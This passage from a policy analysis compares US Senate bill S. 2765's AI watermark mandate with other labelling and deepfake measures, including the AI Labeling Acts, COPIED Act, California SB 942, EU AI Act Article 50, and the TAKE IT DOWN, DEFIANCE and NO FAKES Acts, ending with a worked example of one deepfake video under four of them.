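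The injunction protects only the named plaintiffs. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez had also struck down a companion law, AB 2655, earlier that month. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove election deepfakes. California has appealed, and the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) defends the ruling, partly by arguing that a federal law protecting platforms overrides the state law. That argument would not apply to S. 2765, which was a federal bill and put no duty on platforms.

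Other officials have had similar doubts about AI speech laws. Louisiana's governor vetoed a disclosure bill in 2024, citing the First Amendment and the need for more study. In September 2026 another federal judge, Susan Watters, ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking a state law on election deepfakes (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

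Supporters of a mandate can answer that a hidden mark applied by a company is very different from a disclaimer forced on a speaker. Kohls's video would probably have counted as impersonation under S. 2765. If the FTC had accepted a hidden mark from the company that supplied the voice, Kohls could have posted the same video without an on-screen label spoiling the joke. The company would have disclosed one fact about its own product, much as a meat seller discloses where an animal came from. The bill let the FTC choose between a hidden mark and a visible label, and a visible label would have been much harder to defend.

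Courts may treat duties on AI companies more leniently. A district court refused to block a California law that makes them disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. But a watermark, unlike a description of training data, is inside the customer's own work. The Ninth Circuit has also held that strict scrutiny applies even to a pure transparency rule if it compels non-commercial speech. Fábrega and colleagues warn that hidden marks can also make people's expression traceable, which matters to anyone who criticises a government anonymously.

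S. 2765 would have been easiest to defend where a seller presents AI output as original work, because this could deceive a buyer in an ordinary commercial transaction. But the same test also covers news media, and a newspaper's reporting is not an advertisement. The government has a strong interest in preventing impersonation when the aim is fraud, but the bill did not clearly require deceit and had no exemption for parody. If the FTC had used its own criteria to write a narrow rule for cloned voices in sales calls, the rule would have had a good chance in court. Extending the duty to nearly all AI output would have invited the challenge that FIRE makes to blanket mandates.

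## How it compares with other labelling and deepfake measures

Ricketts's bill was one of many attempts to deal with convincing AI output. The most similar bills in Congress were Schatz's AI Labeling Act, with versions from 2023 and 2026, and the COPIED Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, introduced in 2024 and again in 2025. California and the European Union went further by enacting laws that require AI-generated content to be marked.

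| Measure | Who must act | Content | Mark | Ban on removal | Enforcer | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2765 (2023) | "AI-generating entity" | AI output, including text, that impersonates someone, that its producer represents as original, or that meets FTC criteria | Watermark, in a form the FTC chooses | None | FTC | Expired January 2025 |
| AI Labeling Act of 2023 (S. 2691) | AI systems, with supporting duties for developers and licensees | AI images, video, audio and text | Notice that people can see or hear, plus metadata except for text | Only through contracts with users | FTC | Expired January 2025 |
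| AI Labeling Act of 2026 (S. 4915) | Providers and large platforms | Realistic AI images, video and audio | Clear label and machine-readable record | Yes for platforms; for others, only removal tools and some deceptive conduct | FTC, US and state attorneys general, harmed providers and platforms | Introduced June 2026, not law |
| COPIED Act (S. 1396, 2025) | Makers of commercial AI and creative tools; platforms | AI output and copyrightable works, including text | Provenance information, if the user wants it | Yes for platforms; for others, only when it furthers deceptive or unfair commerce | FTC, state attorneys general, content owners | Introduced April 2025, not law |
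| California SB 942 (2024) | Providers with over one million monthly users | AI images, video and audio | Hidden disclosure, plus a visible one if the user wants it | None for individuals; large platforms from January 2027 | State attorney general, city and county lawyers | Operative August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (2024) | Providers and professional users | AI images, video, audio and text | Machine-readable mark, plus a disclosure for deepfakes and some text | None in Article 50 | National authorities | Applies from August 2026 |

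### Labels and provenance

The AI Labeling Act of 2023 (S. 2691) was broader than Ricketts's bill (S. 2765). The text on Schatz's Senate website covers any image, video, audio or text whose meaning AI has materially changed, whether or not it impersonates anyone. It also requires each item to carry a notice that people can see or hear, so a hidden watermark, which the FTC might have accepted under Ricketts's bill, would not have been enough.

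Schatz's 2023 labelling bill, S. 2691, had a drafting mistake in its central rule, as S. 2765 did. Its main duty fell on "each generative artificial intelligence system", and the FTC cannot fine software. The bill therefore did not quite put the onus "on companies, not consumers", as Schatz said it did, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill targets labels and disclosures on AI products* (2023). It did clearly require developers to forbid customers by contract from removing the notice, and to cut off any who did.

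Schatz corrected the mistake with the AI Labeling Act of 2026, S. 4915, which he introduced on 24 June 2026 with John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. It went to the Commerce Committee, as S. 2765 had. The new bill puts the duty on "each provider" of a generative AI system. It no longer covers text, and it covers an image, video or recording only if a reasonable person would think that AI had not made it, so an obvious cartoon would need no label.

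Covered content would need both a clear label and a machine-readable record of the system, its version, and the date and time. The provider would have to ensure that users and platforms could get a tool to read the record. Platforms with at least ten million monthly US users, or more than $1.5 billion in revenue, would have to tell viewers when a file carries such a record, and could not remove the record. They would also have to try to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage someone gains by dismissing a genuine recording as AI-made. S. 2765 did not address that problem, which a marking law could make worse if people learn to distrust everything.

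The S. 4915 sponsors' press release, *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content* (Office of Sen. John Curtis), opens its background section with the fake Pentagon photograph that Ricketts had used three years earlier. The example fits S. 4915 much better than it fit his bill, because the newer bill's coverage depends on whether a picture is realistic and whether AI changed its meaning. It would therefore cover the photograph without the FTC having to write extra criteria.

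The release is less accurate about text. In it, the Authors Guild endorses the bill, saying that readers deserve to know whether a human wrote what they are reading, and complains of "synthetic books and articles". S. 4915 would not require labels on such books or articles. For text, it only requires chatbots to identify themselves and calls for recommendations from a working group.

The ban on tampering also has a gap. The U.S. Senate text of S. 4915 forbids adding false disclosures to deceive, knowingly distributing unlabelled covered content for financial benefit, and offering tools designed and promoted for removing labels. A person who crops out a label by hand and posts the result without financial benefit does not appear to break any of these rules. A court could award up to $25,000 for a violation and triple that for a repeat within three years. But the bill allows only providers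 and platforms to bring private lawsuits, so the person in the video could not sue.

Schatz's new bill, S. 4915, handles timing worse than S. 2765 did. S. 2765 would have given companies a year to prepare after the FTC issued its standards. S. 4915 sets no start date, so its duties would begin on enactment, even though the working group would have about 15 months to publish the technical standards that the records must follow. Unlike S. 2765, it would let the FTC make exceptions, for instance for trivial pieces of content.

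The *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or COPIED Act, would have the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, set up a partnership with industry to develop voluntary standards for watermarks, provenance information and detection. The 2024 version, S. 4674, included the same partnership, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The 2025 bill would also require NIST to run a public education campaign on deepfakes and watermarks within a year. Ricketts had called for something similar in May 2023 but left it out of his own bill.

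Starting two years after enactment, companies that sell AI generators or tools for making ordinary creative work would have to let users attach provenance information to what they make. Users could decline, which makes the bill weak against deepfakes, since someone who wants to deceive would leave the information off. It would be more useful to a news photographer who wants to prove that a picture is genuine. In that respect, it comes closer than S. 2765 to Stevens's advice to authenticate real recordings at their source.

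The Cantwell, Blackburn and Heinrich bill's strongest provisions protect information that owners choose to attach to their works. Large platforms could not remove this information, except for security research. Nobody could knowingly train a commercial AI system on a work that carries it without the owner's consent, and owners could sue. *Cantwell, Blackburn, Heinrich Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes* (Senate Commerce Committee) lists endorsements mostly from music, broadcasting and newspaper groups, which have an interest in being paid for training data.

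The Senate Commerce Committee's official summary, *The Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act*, describes a general ban on removing provenance information, but under the bill's text an individual breaks the ban only by removing the information knowingly and to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. The summary also refers to lawsuits over "prohibitions on impersonation", but the bill contains no such prohibition.

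House bills took other approaches. H.R. 3831, the *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023), sponsored by New York Democrat Ritchie Torres, would have required the same one-sentence disclaimer on every output of generative AI. H.R. 5586, the *DEEPFAKES Accountability Act* (U.S. Congress, 2023), would have required disclosure from anyone who made a harmful deepfake for distribution online, with an exemption for parody and up to five years in prison for the worst violations. H.R. 7766, the *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), would have required a machine-readable disclosure in AI images, video and audio and barred platforms from removing it. It would have given the FTC two years to write the rules, about four times as long as S. 2765 allowed.

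All three bills expired with the 118th Congress, but H.R. 7766 has had successors. A new *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 8479, kept the disclosure duty. A month later Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced another bill with the same title (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 8893, whose official description mentions only NIST task forces. The House Science Committee approved this second bill by 35 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to *Rep. Foushee-led Generative AI Labeling, Frontier AI Safety, and Data Center Measures* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2026). Members of both parties could evidently agree to develop standards, but they were not voting on whether to require anyone to use them.

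### Measures aimed at a particular harm

The marking duty in S. 2765 applies before anyone knows whether the content will hurt someone. A harmless AI song sold as original work would break the law if it had no watermark, while a cruel deepfake with a proper watermark would comply. Other bills address a particular injury, such as a sexual image made without consent, and regulate the people who cause or spread it.

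The DEFIANCE Act, S. 1837, would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. The victim could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and would have ten years to sue. The defendant would be liable only if they knew the victim had not consented or recklessly ignored that possibility.

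The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House has not voted on it. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on* (2026). Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before its December break.

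President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act into law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person, including realistic AI fakes, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for requests.

The FTC enforces the removal duty through the same legal route that Ricketts chose. Unlike S. 2765, the Act also lets the agency enforce that duty against nonprofit organisations. The Act's sponsor, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who now chairs the Commerce Committee, said in September 2026 that it was the only major AI-related bill to become law in the current Congress, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

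Cruz was then blocking the NO FAKES Act, S. 4591, which would give every American a federal intellectual property right in their own voice and visual likeness. Platforms would have to take down deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The NO FAKES Act therefore centers on consent, which S. 2765 never mentions.

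The Judiciary Committee approved NO FAKES on 18 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). On 30 September, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected and asked whether it could cover satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI videos that Trump shares. Christopher Coons, a co-sponsor, replied that it was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz said he was willing to work with Blackburn, so the bill could come back to the floor, but it will expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

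The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, S. 2770, had also been stopped by an objection, made by Fischer in July 2024. The bill would have banned people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI media of a federal candidate to influence an election. A hidden watermark would have been no defence, because voters would still have been deceived. S. 2770 expired in January 2025. Klobuchar introduced a new version that March, but it has not become law.

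These bills mostly got further than the general labelling bills. Sexual deepfakes have been the easiest subject to legislate on, because the victim is easy to identify and few people will defend the content. NO FAKES and S. 2770 also target specific harms, but they come closer to restricting political speech and parody, and in each case a single senator blocked the bill after a committee had approved it.

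### Marking duties that became law

California passed SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, in September 2024, a few months after AB 3050 stalled. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users and are publicly accessible in the state. This threshold exempts small start-ups, which S. 2765 would have covered.

SB 942 requires a covered company to put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio recording its system creates, but does not cover text. The disclosure must include the company's name, the system and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. The company must also offer users a visible label, which they can decline, and give the public a free tool that detects its hidden disclosures. The tool needs to recognise only that company's output, so someone with a suspicious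 video may have to try several tools.

The law also requires providers that license a model to other companies to make them agree by contract to keep the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure, even if they change the model. If a provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This works for business customers but is much harder to apply to a model that anyone can download anonymously.

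California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, less than a tenth of the FTC's current maximum, but each day counts as a separate violation. The state postponed the law's start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, and the same amendments added duties that begin later. From January 2027, large platforms must tell users about provenance information they find in content and may not knowingly remove it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let people attach such information to what they record.

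Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the law closest to S. 2765 in scope, because it includes text and leaves the choice of technique open. It assigns duties more clearly than the bill does. Providers must make AI output detectable through a machine-readable mark, where technically feasible. People who use AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that does not spoil the viewer's enjoyment is enough.

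Ricketts's bill had none of these qualifications. With them, a newspaper that edits AI drafts knows whether the rules apply to it, and a company doesn't have to do what is technically impossible. The EU's fines are also much larger, at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted that summer, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks. It gave new systems no grace period and did not postpone the duty to disclose deepfakes.

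### One video under four measures

Suppose a user asks a popular commercial service for a realistic video of a serving US senator announcing her resignation. She never made the announcement and did not agree to the video. The user declines any optional label, crops out any visible one, and posts the video on a large social network without earning anything from it.

S. 2765 would have covered the video because it impersonates a specific individual. It would have required a watermark that met the FTC's standards. The watermark might have been a hidden signal or a line of text across the picture, and either the service or the user might have been responsible for adding it. The user could then have cropped it out, and the social network would have had no duty to look for it or to tell viewers anything.

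Under S. 4915, the service would have to add both a clear label and a machine-readable record. Cropping the video would remove the label but might leave the record, and the network would then have to tell viewers that the video was AI-made. If the record was lost too, perhaps because the user filmed the screen, the network would have no duty to identify the video. The user would probably have broken no rule, because they made no money and added no false information.

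SB 942 requires the service to embed a hidden disclosure and to offer the visible label that this user declined. A journalist who suspected the video could upload it to the service's free detection tool, but only if she guessed which service had made it. The state law does not require the network to show viewers anything until the platform duties begin in January 2027.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover the video because it is not intimate. If the user had instead made a realistic sexual video of the senator, publishing it would usually be a federal crime, and the network would have to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. A hidden watermark would not change either rule, although it would have been all that S. 2765 required.
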